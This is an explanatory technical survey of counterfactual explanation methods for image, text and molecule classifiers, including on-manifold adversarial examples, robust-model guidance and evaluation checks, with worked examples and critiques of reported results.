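A search that stays on the data manifold can still produce an ordinary photograph of a cat that the classifier labels as a dog. This is an on-manifold adversarial example, an input that looks like real data and changes the classifier's output without belonging to the new class.

### Realistic mistakes

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, gave a formal definition. If x has the true label y, a changed version x′ is an on-manifold adversarial example when

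f(x′) ≠ y, but p(y | x′) > p(c | x′) for every other class c

Here f(x′) is the classifier's label, and p(y | x′) is the true probability that an image like x′ belongs to class y.

The invented cat classifier with the score 2 × ears + 250 × texture has no such examples. If cats and dogs are equally common, its score is exactly the logarithm of the odds that the animal is a cat, so whenever it answers "dog", a dog really is more likely. Real networks are less perfect. Suppose the training photographs happened to show more dogs than cats on grass, and a network learned

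score = 2 × ears + 250 × texture − 8 × lawn

where lawn has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both species outside the training set. A typical cat on a fairly green lawn, at 1.9, scores 14.5 − 15.2 = −0.7. The network labels it a dog, though anyone can see it is a cat.

This picture is an on-manifold adversarial example and also an excellent explanation. Only the lawn has visibly changed, so the viewer learns that the network relies on a shortcut. A realistic image explains much less if nobody can name what changed, or if the change works only because the score happens to dip at that exact point. A good remedy would remove such images but keep the picture of the cat on the lawn.

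To find out where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold, Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. Their program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifts, stretches and rotates them. For ordinary adversarial examples, the nearest image the program could draw was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold.

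They then attacked the codes instead of the pixels. For real images, they trained a separate generator on each class, so the one for handwritten 8s could draw only 8s. They moved each number in the code by at most 0.3, in whatever direction raised the classifier's error. This was harder than an ordinary attack, but it often worked. One successful change removed the tail of an 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. On celebrity faces, most of the results weren't very realistic because the generators weren't good enough.

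As the training set grew, the classifiers made fewer errors on normal test images and the attacks on codes succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks worked about as well as before. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on new images.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) tested an extreme case of this, using 66 million artificial training images. Restricting the attack to the manifold made it over 90% less effective, and the images that remained vulnerable were also harder for people to classify. But the study also found that such a classifier becomes harder to train as the number of dimensions grows. Photographs have many dimensions, and nobody has perfect labels for them.

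Latent search on photographs can therefore still produce images that only fool the classifier. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, followed the gradient directly in the latent space of a modern autoencoder and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes.

### Explaining a robust model instead

One remedy is to replace the classifier with a robust model. In the cat example, such a model would respond only to the ears and the lawn, which people can see, and ignore the faint texture, which an attacker can easily reverse.

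The effect is large on real images. Zaher and colleagues ran Dombrowski and colleagues' latent search on classifiers of animal faces. Switching from an ordinary classifier to a robust one improved the FID from 25.4 to 13.2.

*Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) found a similar benefit in retinal images. When an ordinary classifier guided the change from healthy to diseased, the new lesions were hardly noticeable. Guidance from a robust classifier produced more realistic ones. When changing diseased images to healthy ones, the diffusion model removed lesions even with the ordinary classifier's guidance, perhaps because it tends to fill in healthy tissue anyway.

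A robust model's explanations may not apply to the network in use. "Change the ears" may be a true explanation of the robust cat classifier while the network in use still relies mostly on texture. The owner could solve this by switching to the robust model, but robust models are usually less accurate. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) compared several ImageNet classifiers. The robust one was right 57.9% of the time and the best ordinary one 87.8%, though the ordinary one also had 14 times as many parameters.

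### Borrowing a robust model's gradient

DVCE, the diffusion method that adds a robust classifier, limits that classifier's influence on each step to an angle α. Let v be the direction of the explained classifier's gradient, and let w⊥ be the direction of the part of the robust gradient that is at right angles to v. Both have length 1. When the two gradients disagree by more than α, the search moves along

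u = cos α · v + sin α · w⊥

The main objection is still that the picture may show what the robust model uses rather than what the explained model uses. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which introduced DVCE, partly answers this. For any α below 90°, a small step along u raises the explained classifier's score for the wanted class. At 30°, the score rises 87% as fast as it would along the explained classifier's own gradient, since cos 30° is 0.87.

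That is correct, but the robust model can still change the direction a lot. Suppose the explained classifier has the gradient (2, 250) for ears and texture, and the robust classifier has (1, 0). The explained classifier's direction is about (0.008, 1), while the combined direction at 30° is about (0.51, 0.86). The ears therefore change more than sixty times as much per step, although the explained classifier hardly uses them.

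Farid and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients while making counterfactuals for 100 photographs. It was over 60° in about 98% of cases, so DVCE combines the gradients at nearly every step. (In an image with 196,608 numbers, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular.) In the examples Farid and colleagues show, removing the explained classifier made little difference to the pictures.

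Väth and colleagues tested this more systematically, using seven classifiers that included one with random weights, which had learned nothing. For each, they tried to change 300 photographs into a related class, such as cheetahs into leopards, with and without the robust model's guidance. They then asked several other classifiers whether the results belonged to the new class. These are the results for five of the seven, with the lowest and highest shares from the other classifiers:

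| Explained classifier | Flip rate, guided | Flip rate, unguided | Others agree, guided | Others agree, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 71% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| Random weights | 0% | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |

When the robust model provided guidance, the other classifiers assigned the target class to about a fifth of the random network's "counterfactuals". Without the guidance, that rate fell almost to zero. The random network can't have contributed anything meaningful, so the leopards in the images must have come from the robust model.

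Väth and colleagues suggest rejecting any image that doesn't change the explained classifier's decision. This would remove all of the random network's images. But when an image does change a trained classifier's decision, this test can't show where the visible change came from. For example, an image can contain leopard spots that came from the robust model and noise that changes the classifier's decision.

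Farid and colleagues propose a filter that needs no robust model. Like C-VCE, it compares a diffusion model's noise predictions with and without the wanted class, and the difference points towards that class. For each image patch, the filter keeps the gradient of the classifier being explained if it is within about 50° of that difference, and otherwise sets it to zero.

This filter can remove parts of the classifier's gradient but can't add a robust model's biases to it. It can still hide a fault in the classifier. For example, if the classifier relies on lawns to recognize dogs but the diffusion model doesn't associate the two, the filter may remove the part of the gradient that would have added a lawn.

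### Searching on a smoothed copy

The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), from Bender and colleagues, deals with small dips in a classifier's score. Suppose s measures how far a realistic picture has moved from cat towards dog, and the score is

f(s) = 1 − s + 0.1 sin(40s)

where a positive score means "cat". The overall trend is simple, and the score reaches zero around s = 1. But at s = 0 the ripple is four times as steep as the trend, so a search that follows the gradient starts off in the wrong direction and gets stuck at s = −0.03, with a score of 0.94.

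Averaging the score over nearby values of s, weighted by a bell curve of standard deviation 0.1, shrinks the ripple by a factor of about 3,000 and leaves the trend unchanged, so the search can follow the trend to the boundary.

Averaging over all the neighbours of a photograph would take far too long. Bender and colleagues instead train a surrogate, a second network that imitates the classifier. Its training includes adversarial examples, blends of pairs of images, and softened labels, and it uses smoother activation functions. SCE then works as follows:

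1. Start with the original image, so z = x.
2. Add noise to z, denoise it with a diffusion model, and run the surrogate on the result. Take a step that lowers the surrogate's score for the current class:

   z ← z − γ∇(f̂ ∘ d ∘ … ∘ d)(z + ε)

Here f̂ is the surrogate, d is one denoising step, ε is the noise and γ is the step size.
3. Block changes that repeat an earlier counterfactual for the same image.
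4. Restore the regions that barely changed.
5. Run the original classifier. Stop if its score is below a threshold τ; otherwise return to step 2.

The procedure repeats until it has the desired number of counterfactuals, which was one or two per image in the experiments. It then groups similar ones and ranks the groups by the size of the change.

The threshold matters because the original classifier's score still has ripples. In the example above, f first drops below zero at about s = 0.9, rises above it again, and only later stays negative. With τ = 0, the search could stop in that first dip, where the averaged score still corresponds to "cat". With τ = −0.1, it would continue to about s = 1.04, where the averaged score also corresponds to "dog".

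Bender and colleagues tested each part of SCE on artificial images of a square against a plain background. The label depends on the brightness of the square, but background brightness nearly always matches it in training, and the classifier learned to rely on the background. They measured the non-adversarial rate, which is the share of examples that flip the classifier's decision and also flip that of a separately trained surrogate, out of all those that flip the classifier's.

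| Version | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete SCE | 100% | 96.1% |
| Without smoothing | 2% | 50% |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% |
| Without restoring unchanged regions | 100% | 93.6% |
| Without blocking repeats | 98% | 89% |

Without smoothing, only 2% of attempts reached the other class. This shows that smoothing helps the search reach that class, but it is weak evidence that smoothing prevents adversarial examples, because the 50% figure is based only on those few successful attempts. The diffusion model had the clearest effect on the non-adversarial rate.

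### What the non-adversarial rate can show

To calculate this rate, Bender and colleagues train a new network to imitate the original classifier, starting from different random weights. If a change exploits a quirk of the original's weights, the new network probably won't react to it. In this table, each cell gives the flip rate followed by the non-adversarial rate, both in percent:

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
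|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99 / 98 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 81 / 93 |
| Blond hair | 51 / 80 | 92 / 64 | 75 / 52 | 91 / 98 |
| Smiling, with a copyright tag as shortcut | 34 / 56 | 89 / 12 | 58 / 15 | 94 / 100 |
| The same, with a vision transformer | 59 / 55 | 90 / 16 | 75 / 11 | 67 / 64 |
| Squares | 3 / 100 | 32 / 28 | 24 / 37 | 100 / 96 |
| Tumour tissue, with the hospital as shortcut | 57 / 29 | 93 / 45 | 78 / 60 | 53 / 100 |

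The non-adversarial rate counts only images that flipped the classifier, so it needs to be read with the flip rate. ACE's perfect score on the squares comes from the 3% of attempts that flipped the classifier. On tumour tissue, SCE has a non-adversarial rate of 100% against FastDiME's 60%, but it flips fewer images. Across all attempts, 53% of SCE's images and 46.5% of FastDiME's flipped both networks, a much smaller difference.

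The comparison also favours SCE, because SCE searches on a network trained to imitate the classifier and the test uses another such network. The two imitations probably have more in common with each other than either has with the original, so a change that works on one is likely to work on the other. DiME doesn't get this advantage because it searches on the original classifier.

Even in a fair comparison, a high rate wouldn't prove that the changes mean anything to people, since adversarial examples often transfer between networks. If the surrogate relied on the same fur texture as the cat classifier, an invisible change to that texture would flip both networks' decisions and count as non-adversarial. CADEX's loan explanations usually transferred to a random forest too, but that alone doesn't make them meaningful.

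A low rate can also come from an accurate explanation. Suppose the original classifier reacts to a rare kind of camera glare that was absent from the surrogate's training images. A counterfactual that adds the glare reveals a real fault, but the surrogate never learned that fault, so its label doesn't change. The rate would count this counterfactual as adversarial, even though the auditor would want to see it.

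The result therefore depends on how the surrogate was trained. If it was trained against attacks, it may ignore the fur texture, so an accurate explanation based on texture would fail the test, though it might pass with an ordinary surrogate. Väth and colleagues similarly take the low agreement of their panel of classifiers as a sign that the explained classifiers rely on features that aren't essential to the class, not as a fault in the counterfactual method. They think users should know about this reliance.

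The reported results also depend heavily on which network classifies the counterfactuals. Swin, another accurate ordinary network, assigned the target class to 20% of the counterfactuals generated for ConvNeXt without guidance, while the robust network did so for only 1%.

The evidence for SCE is better on the squares, where the researchers knew which feature mattered. Bender and colleagues compared how often each method changed the background with how often the background was the dominant feature. The ratio was 1.04 for SCE, 0.37 for ACE, 0.07 for FastDiME and zero for DiME. This test directly checks whether the explanation shows what the classifier uses, but it requires a dataset where the dominant feature is known.

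The objection to DVCE's robust model also applies to SCE's surrogate, since adversarial training makes the surrogate robust too. It is weaker there because the surrogate learns from the explained classifier's outputs, so it should learn the classifier's reliance on the lawn. It may still miss the reliance on fur texture. SCE would then change the ears and check whether this flips the original classifier's decision. If changing the ears alone weren't enough, the search would fail, which is better than producing a misleading image. But if the diffusion model changed the texture along with the ears, the check would pass and viewers would attribute the flip to the ears.

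Bender and colleagues (2026) are more critical of this approach. They write that gradient-based searches, including SCE, are slow and often produce adversarial noise, and that SCE can separate two features only if they are in different parts of the image. Their newer method, DiDAE, makes a single edit along a direction from a fixed list and checks whether the real classifier's decision changes. Because DiDAE doesn't follow a gradient, it has much less opportunity to build up tiny changes tailored to one network.

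### Paths measured by a robust network

Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), from Zaher and colleagues, uses a robust network to measure distance. Let hₖ(x) be the activity in layer k of that network for image x, and let Nₖ be the number of values in the layer. The matrix

G(x) = Σₖ (1/Nₖ) Jₖᵀ Jₖ

gives the length of a small change at x, where Jₖ contains the slopes of layer k with respect to the pixels. A change δ has the squared length δᵀGδ, which is large if the robust network's activity changes a lot. To measure changes in a generator's code, PCG uses JᵀGJ, where J is the generator's Jacobian.

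PCG then builds a path of codes z₀, …, z_T, from the original image to one in the new class. The path has an energy

E = (T/2) Σᵢ Σₖ (1/Nₖ) |hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))|²

where g is the generator and T, the number of steps along the path, is usually 10. Because the energy squares each difference, a path with even steps is cheaper than one with a sudden jump. Covering a distance of 10 in steps of 5 and 5 gives squares that add up to 50, while steps of 1 and 9 give 82. The path with the least energy is a geodesic, a shortest path in this geometry.

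In the first phase, PCG picks a real photograph from the new class, such as a dog, and draws a straight line in the latent space from the cat's code to the dog's. It keeps both ends fixed and spends 200 optimisation steps moving the points between them to lower the energy. This produces a smooth transition from the original cat to the chosen dog.

The dog may look nothing like the cat, so the second phase brings the end of the path closer. It frees the endpoint and minimises

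E + λ · loss(f(g(z_T)), y′)

for 300 steps, where f is the explained classifier and y′ is the wanted class. The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and becomes five times larger every 50 steps. At the same intervals, PCG looks along the path for the point closest to the original that the classifier already labels "dog". That point becomes the new endpoint, and PCG adds points in between to restore the path's length.

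Zaher and colleagues write that their geometry heavily penalizes adversarial directions, but their formula gives no penalty to changes the robust network ignores. If that network responds only to ears, lowering the fur texture by 0.06 adds no penalty, while moving the ears halfway to a dog's adds a large one. The path to "dog" with the lowest penalty is therefore still an invisible change in texture, if the generator can draw it.

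PCG probably avoids that route because its endpoint starts at a real dog and moves towards the cat, passing through recognisable dogs first. Zaher and colleagues call this initialization critical. The choice of dog matters less. When they repeated the search from 15 different target photographs per cat, the average perceptual distance between the resulting counterfactuals was only about a fifth of that between random dog photographs.

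### The results on animal faces

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other latent searches on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. RSGD and RSGD-C both correct each step for the curvature of the manifold, but RSGD uses distances in pixels, while RSGD-C uses distances in the features of the classifier being explained.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
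| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues' search | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

FID here compares the counterfactuals with real photographs of the new class, using an ordinary network's features. Robust FID uses a robust network's features instead. Lower scores are better for both.

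The semantic margin measures whether a counterfactual resembles real animals of the wanted class. It is the average distance to the 16 nearest training images from other classes minus the average distance to the 16 nearest from the wanted class, again using a robust network's features. A positive margin means that the supposed dog is closer to real dogs than to other animals.

REVISE had the highest flip rate and the lowest margin. The classifier assigned 98% of REVISE's images to the new class, but on average the images were closer to animals of other classes.

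The evaluation favours PCG, however. Zaher and colleagues measured the margin with a different robust network from the one that guides the search, which rules out the simplest kind of circularity. But adversarial training tends to make networks respond to similar features, so a method guided by one robust network should also score well on another. PCG's lead over the next-best method is much smaller on ordinary FID (8.3 against 12.7) than on robust FID (9.1 against 28.3). REVISE's images were closer to the originals in straight-line pixel distance, which REVISE minimises.

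In a separate experiment in the same paper, PCG has a margin of only 0.42 with what appear to be the same settings. This is still well above the other methods' margins.

The margin would also penalise the picture of the cat on the lawn. A robust network would classify that picture as a cat, so the margin would be negative, even though the picture correctly shows that the classifier mistakes lawns for dogs. A high margin is evidence that a picture resembles a dog, but not that the classifier uses the features that make it resemble one.

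Zaher and colleagues respond to concerns about the robust network by keeping it separate from the classifier and using it only to measure distance. They aim to explain ordinary classifiers, not robust ones. But they also write that PCG's behaviour is "driven primarily by the induced robust geometry", whether or not the explained classifier is robust. They present this as a strength, and it does help realism, but it is a serious weakness in an explanation because two classifiers that rely on different features could get nearly the same picture. The classifier determines where along the path the label changes and influences the endpoint, but the generator and the robust network largely determine what the path looks like.

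Their examples with two different classifiers don't settle this. For both, PCG changed the ears, muzzle and fur but kept the pose and background. This could be because both classifiers rely on those features, or because PCG changes them regardless of what the classifier relies on. A better test would be to run PCG on a classifier known to use the background and see whether the background changes.

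## Changing text, graphs and molecules

A photograph can become slightly brighter, but a sentence can't contain slightly more of the word "wonderful", and a molecule can't lose a tenth of a bond. Text and graphs change only in whole steps. (A graph, in this sense, is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds.)

A small step along the gradient therefore has no direct meaning. A language network represents each word as a list of numbers, and a gradient can be computed with respect to those numbers, but a small step usually leads to a point that matches no word. Rounding to the nearest word then gives back the original. CADEX handled categories by switching to an option once its column passed a threshold. That is manageable with three options, but with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 600,000 versions that differ in one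 word and about 170 billion that differ in two.

The gradient can still help to rank candidates. If e is the list of numbers for the current word and e′ the list for a possible replacement, the swap changes the score by roughly ∇f · (e′ − e). This estimate takes little enough computation to make for all 600,000 swaps, and the search then runs the network on the most promising ones. But the estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two words, and the best-scoring swap may well produce gibberish.

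Some graph methods use fractional values during the search and round them at the end, which can undo the flip. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) compared several graph methods in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* and found that two of them count flips on impossible graphs, where bonds are fractional or a single atom has several types at once. Bechtoldt and Bender therefore rounded every result before counting flips.

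Newer methods avoid the problem by having a generator propose complete edits. For text, the generator is usually a language model.

### Rewriting a text until the label changes

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, introduced a method called iFlip:

1. Give a language model the text, its current label and the wanted label, and ask for a minimal rewrite.
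2. Run the classifier on the rewrite, and stop if it returns the wanted label.
3. Otherwise, give the language model some feedback and ask for a revision, up to five times.

Here is an invented illustration, in which the wanted label is "negative":

| Attempt | Sentence | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The plot is thin but the cast is wonderful. | positive, 93% |
| 1 | The plot is thin but the cast is decent. | positive, 71% |
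| 2 | The plot is thin and the cast is wasted. | negative, 96% |

After the first attempt, the feedback could take three forms. Confidence feedback would be the label and the 71%. Attribution feedback would list the words that mattered most according to a method such as SHAP or LIME, perhaps "decent" and "but". Natural-language feedback would be the language model's critique of its own attempt, for example that "decent" is still mild praise.

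The second attempt changes two words, though "wasted" alone might have been enough. iFlip stops at the first success, so checking this requires restoring "but" and running the classifier again.

(Anyone reusing the confidence and attribution prompts that Wang and colleagues print will have to reword them. They tell the language model that its rewrite already has the desired label and should now move closer to the original, which doesn't fit a method that revises only failures.)

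Wang and colleagues tested iFlip on film reviews (IMDb), news articles in four topics (AG News) and pairs of sentences (SNLI). In SNLI, a classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows flip rates for BERT, an older and fairly small language network, with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator:

| Method | Reviews | News | SNLI, first sentence edited | SNLI, second sentence edited |
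|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE (one attempt) | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| Causal What-Ifs (repeated self-review) | 92.2% | 63.6% | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| iFlip, confidence | 99.6% | 89.0% | 58.0% | 64.2% |
| iFlip, SHAP | 99.6% | 86.0% | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| iFlip, natural language | 99.6% | 90.0% | 56.6% | 68.0% |

The gain on news came with larger rewrites. Similarity to the original, where 1 means the same meaning, was 0.53 for iFlip with natural-language feedback and 0.71 for FIZLE.

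These rates also count any change of label, even to a class other than the intended one. In one example, the first sentence describes a girl pushing a scooter over grass and the second is "The girl is outside". The classifier labels the pair neutral, although the second sentence clearly follows from the first. A rewrite meant to change the label to contradiction moved the girl indoors, but the label changed to entailment. Either BERT was bad at this task or somebody mixed up the label names, and either way the SNLI figures are hard to interpret.

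The loop and its feedback explain only part of iFlip's lead. With the smallest generator, OLMo2-7B, iFlip needed an average of 0.13 revisions per film review, so more than 80% of first attempts must have worked. FIZLE flipped 58.5% of the reviews in a single attempt with the same generator, so most of the difference there probably comes from the prompt.

The content of the feedback matters surprisingly little. On news, OLMo2-7B reached 74.2% with no feedback, 79.4% with a random list of "important" words, and 80.2% with SHAP's list. When it edited the first sentence of SNLI pairs, it reached 67.2% with random words and only 58.7% with SHAP's. The list normally contains at least ten words, and many SNLI sentences are hardly longer than that, so the list can't direct the generator to particular words.

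Stopping at the first successful flip matters much more, because later revisions often undid it. Without this stopping rule, the flip rate on film reviews with confidence feedback fell from 96.4% to 67.7%. In a user study by Wang and colleagues, people strongly preferred iFlip's rewrites, but the study had only three participants and ten news articles.

Like an image generator, a language model can fail to reveal a classifier's faults. If the classifier had learned to associate the word "Tuesday" with bad reviews, a language model prompted to make a review negative would be unlikely to add that word. The crude search over single-word swaps may be better for finding such faults.

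### Language models on their own decisions

When a language model makes the decision itself, a user can ask it what change to the input would have changed its decision. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that these explanations often do not match the model's decision on the changed input.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also measured how close a model's counterfactuals come to the smallest change that would alter its decision. They built three small datasets about incomes, house prices and heart disease, each containing every combination of values for two to four features. They described each case in words and recorded the model's decision on it, so they knew exactly where the decision boundary was. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and had it classify that counterfactual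 in a new conversation.

When the seven models were not asked for small changes, they nearly always succeeded, but by changing far too much. When asked what would bring a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave a correct but almost useless answer 46% of the time: the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models made changes that were too small. On the income data, the average share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

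The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 70B suggests that the failure comes from not considering whether a change would flip the model's own decision. In 30 samples, the model compared distances correctly but never considered this. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failure, since o3 picked the closest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials. Unstable decisions don't explain it either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, where 91% of the failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings of the task.

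All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. Larger models flip their own decisions more often. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on film reviews and sentence pairs. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the flip rate. With the simplest prompt, the smallest Llama model flipped its label for 3% of the reviews and the largest for 82%.

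This rate, which Kalyvas and colleagues call faithfulness, is a weak test of self-knowledge. In their sample prompt, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Any competent classifier would change its label, and because all three descriptions change at once, the example doesn't show whether one edit would have been enough. The team measured how close the edited texts were to the originals, but for ordinary text they couldn't find the smallest edit that would change the label.

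They also asked the model to list the decisive words first and then edit only those. The edits usually became smaller and overlapped more with words people had marked as evidence, but didn't flip the label more reliably. So a prompt can make an explanation look more sensible without making it more accurate.

Explanations in ordinary prose contain some information about a model's behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and asked other models to use them to predict the explained model's decisions on similar cases. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. But roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. The study didn't ask for minimal counterfactuals.

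It is safer to edit the prompt and run the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this with an agent that notices odd behaviour, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. Training models on the results of these experiments made them better at predicting which edits would change their own answers, including in settings outside the training data. Models may therefore be able to learn some of the ability that Mayne and colleagues found missing.

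### Replaying the noise in a molecule

Random edits to a molecule usually make it invalid, because so many combinations of atoms and bonds are forbidden. Bechtoldt and Bender's method, GDCE-I, uses a diffusion model to propose edits, as the methods for photographs do. The noise consists of random switches of atoms and bonds to other types, with "no bond" counted as a type. The diffusion model learns to undo these switches, given the label that the explained classifier assigned to the molecule.

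At each step, the diffusion model gives a probability pₖ to every type k that an atom or bond could have. One way to draw a type with exactly these probabilities is to add a random number gₖ from a Gumbel distribution to each log pₖ and pick the type with the largest total. This separates the random numbers from the probabilities, which are the only part of the draw that depends on the wanted class.

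GDCE-I adds noise to the molecule step by step and saves every version. It then works backwards and constructs random numbers that make the diffusion model reproduce each saved version under the original label. Replaying these numbers with that label returns the original molecule exactly. Replaying them with the other label changes an atom or bond only if the new probabilities outweigh the random numbers.

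Suppose an atom is carbon or nitrogen, and the recorded numbers are 0.3 for carbon and 0.8 for nitrogen. With invented probabilities, two carbon atoms in a molecule that contains a benzene ring (a ring of six carbon atoms) might turn out like this:

| Label and atom | Probability of carbon | Total for carbon | Total for nitrogen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ring", either atom | 0.90 | 0.19 | −1.50 | carbon |
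| "No ring", atom in the ring | 0.20 | −1.31 | 0.58 | nitrogen |
| "No ring", atom elsewhere | 0.85 | 0.14 | −1.10 | carbon |

GDCE-I starts the replay from a version with little noise and runs the classifier on the result. If the label hasn't changed, it tries again from a noisier version.

Recording the random numbers is the main novelty, but it made little difference to the results. On one dataset, Bechtoldt and Bender also tried fresh random numbers. These flipped 100% of the molecules, compared with 97% for the recorded ones, and left slightly more of each molecule intact.

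### A flip can be convincing and chemically impossible

Bechtoldt and Bender tested GDCE-I on two collections of molecules. In Mutagenicity, the classifier predicts whether a compound causes mutations in *Salmonella* bacteria, and in Benzene, it predicts whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. They explained two kinds of classifier. GCN's input specifies only which atoms are bonded, while GINE's also includes the type of each bond.

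For chemical validity, they used RDKit, a standard chemistry program that rejects molecules with impossible bonds. The paper first defines this score as the share of counterfactuals that RDKit accepts, but its conclusion describes the same figures as the share that are both non-adversarial and valid. The second description fits the results better, because no method's validity score exceeds its share of non-adversarial flips. On that reading, each column adds a condition to the one before, and all figures are shares of all the molecules tested:

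| Data and classifier | Flips the classifier | Also flips the surrogate | Also chemically valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 97.0% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| Mutagenicity, GINE | 77.0% | 62.8% | 53.4% |
| Benzene, GCN | 88.8% | 85.8% | 36.0% |
| Benzene, GINE | 94.8% | 93.8% | 28.6% |

For Benzene, the paper's conclusion combines figures from two experiments, 94.8% and 93.8% with GINE and 36.0% with GCN. The second column is measured differently from the non-adversarial rate used for images, which covers only the examples that flip the classifier. By that definition, the rates are 91.3% for Mutagenicity with GCN and 98.9% for Benzene with GINE.

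Part of the shortfall comes from the data. Only 97.6% of unaltered molecules pass RDKit's test in Mutagenicity, and 89.1% in Benzene, where the 25-atom limit cuts some rings short. This doesn't explain most of the gap in Benzene. About three quarters of the flips there swapped atoms without adding or removing bonds, typically replacing a ring carbon with a nitrogen. Carbon forms four bonds and neutral nitrogen only three, so this swap fails if the carbon also holds a side group, which may be why so many results were invalid.

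The two tests can give opposite results. On Benzene, 97% of the flips found by CF², an older method that can only delete bonds, also flipped the surrogate, but none of its results counted as valid. No program can check whether a photograph is impossible, so with photographs the 97% would have looked excellent.

The changes aren't always small either. In Mutagenicity with GCN, the number of bonds that GDCE-I added or removed equalled about a third of the bonds in the original molecule. Many of the edits were still in a sensible place. Chemists know that a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) attached to a benzene ring often makes a compound mutagenic. GDCE-I changed the classifier's label for 115 of the 116 test molecules that had this structure and were labelled mutagenic, and 93% of the counterfactuals changed the structure. In one of them, a group with sulphur in place of nitrogen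 replaced the nitro group. This is good evidence about what the classifier uses, but only a laboratory test could show whether the new compound is harmless.

For Benzene, a program can check whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, so no laboratory is needed. Of the chemically valid results, 86.4% had gained or lost a ring as intended, including all of those meant to lose one. The remaining 13.6% were therefore chemically valid molecules without a benzene ring that GINE labelled as having one, even though it made no mistakes on the ordinary test molecules. Most of them must have changed the surrogate's prediction too, since only about 1% of all flips failed to do so.

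## Checking the explanation and using it to repair a model

Most counterfactuals are harder to confirm than a change to a benzene ring, so they need several separate checks. This table lists the checks that take the least effort first, and there is little point in continuing once a counterfactual fails one.

| Check | How to measure it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The decision still changes | Save the changed input, load it again and run the model | Rounding undoes the flip |
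| Every rule holds | Test each rule on the saved version | 20 instalments of £125 for a £3,000 loan |
| Few features changed | Count them, then undo them one at a time | Five changes where one would do |
| Restarts agree or find separate routes | Repeat the search from different starting points | Each run changes a different handful of features |
| A similar input gets a similar explanation | Alter the original slightly and search again | An extra £100 of income turns "save more" into "borrow less" |

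### Checking the saved version

Saving the result of a search can undo the flip, because the search uses fractions of a brightness step and saving rounds each input to the nearest whole step. For the photograph with 150,528 inputs and weights of 0.001, moving every input by 0.4 of a step in the helpful direction raises the score by about 0.24, perhaps from 0.41 to 0.65. Rounding then restores the original photograph and its score of 0.41.

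The same problem can occur with categories. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places the options of a category at equal distances around a circle. With four options at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, a search might flip the decision at 40°, but that rounds to 0°, the applicant's original option. The program also judges success with a surrogate model, and if none of its 30 attempts reaches the wanted class, it returns the failed attempt that changes the input least. Users therefore have to run the real model on the final result.

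Compliance with the rules is best reported as a single figure, the share of all attempts that both flip the decision and obey every rule. If 80% of attempts flip the decision and 80% obey every rule, as few as 60% may do both.

### Counting changes in a photograph

The number of changed pixels says little about how many things changed in a picture. When Bender and colleagues evaluated SCE, they counted changes in attributes instead. For faces, a separate network scored 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "blond", before and after the change. They then computed

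sparsity = 1 − (average size of the other changes) / (size of the largest change)

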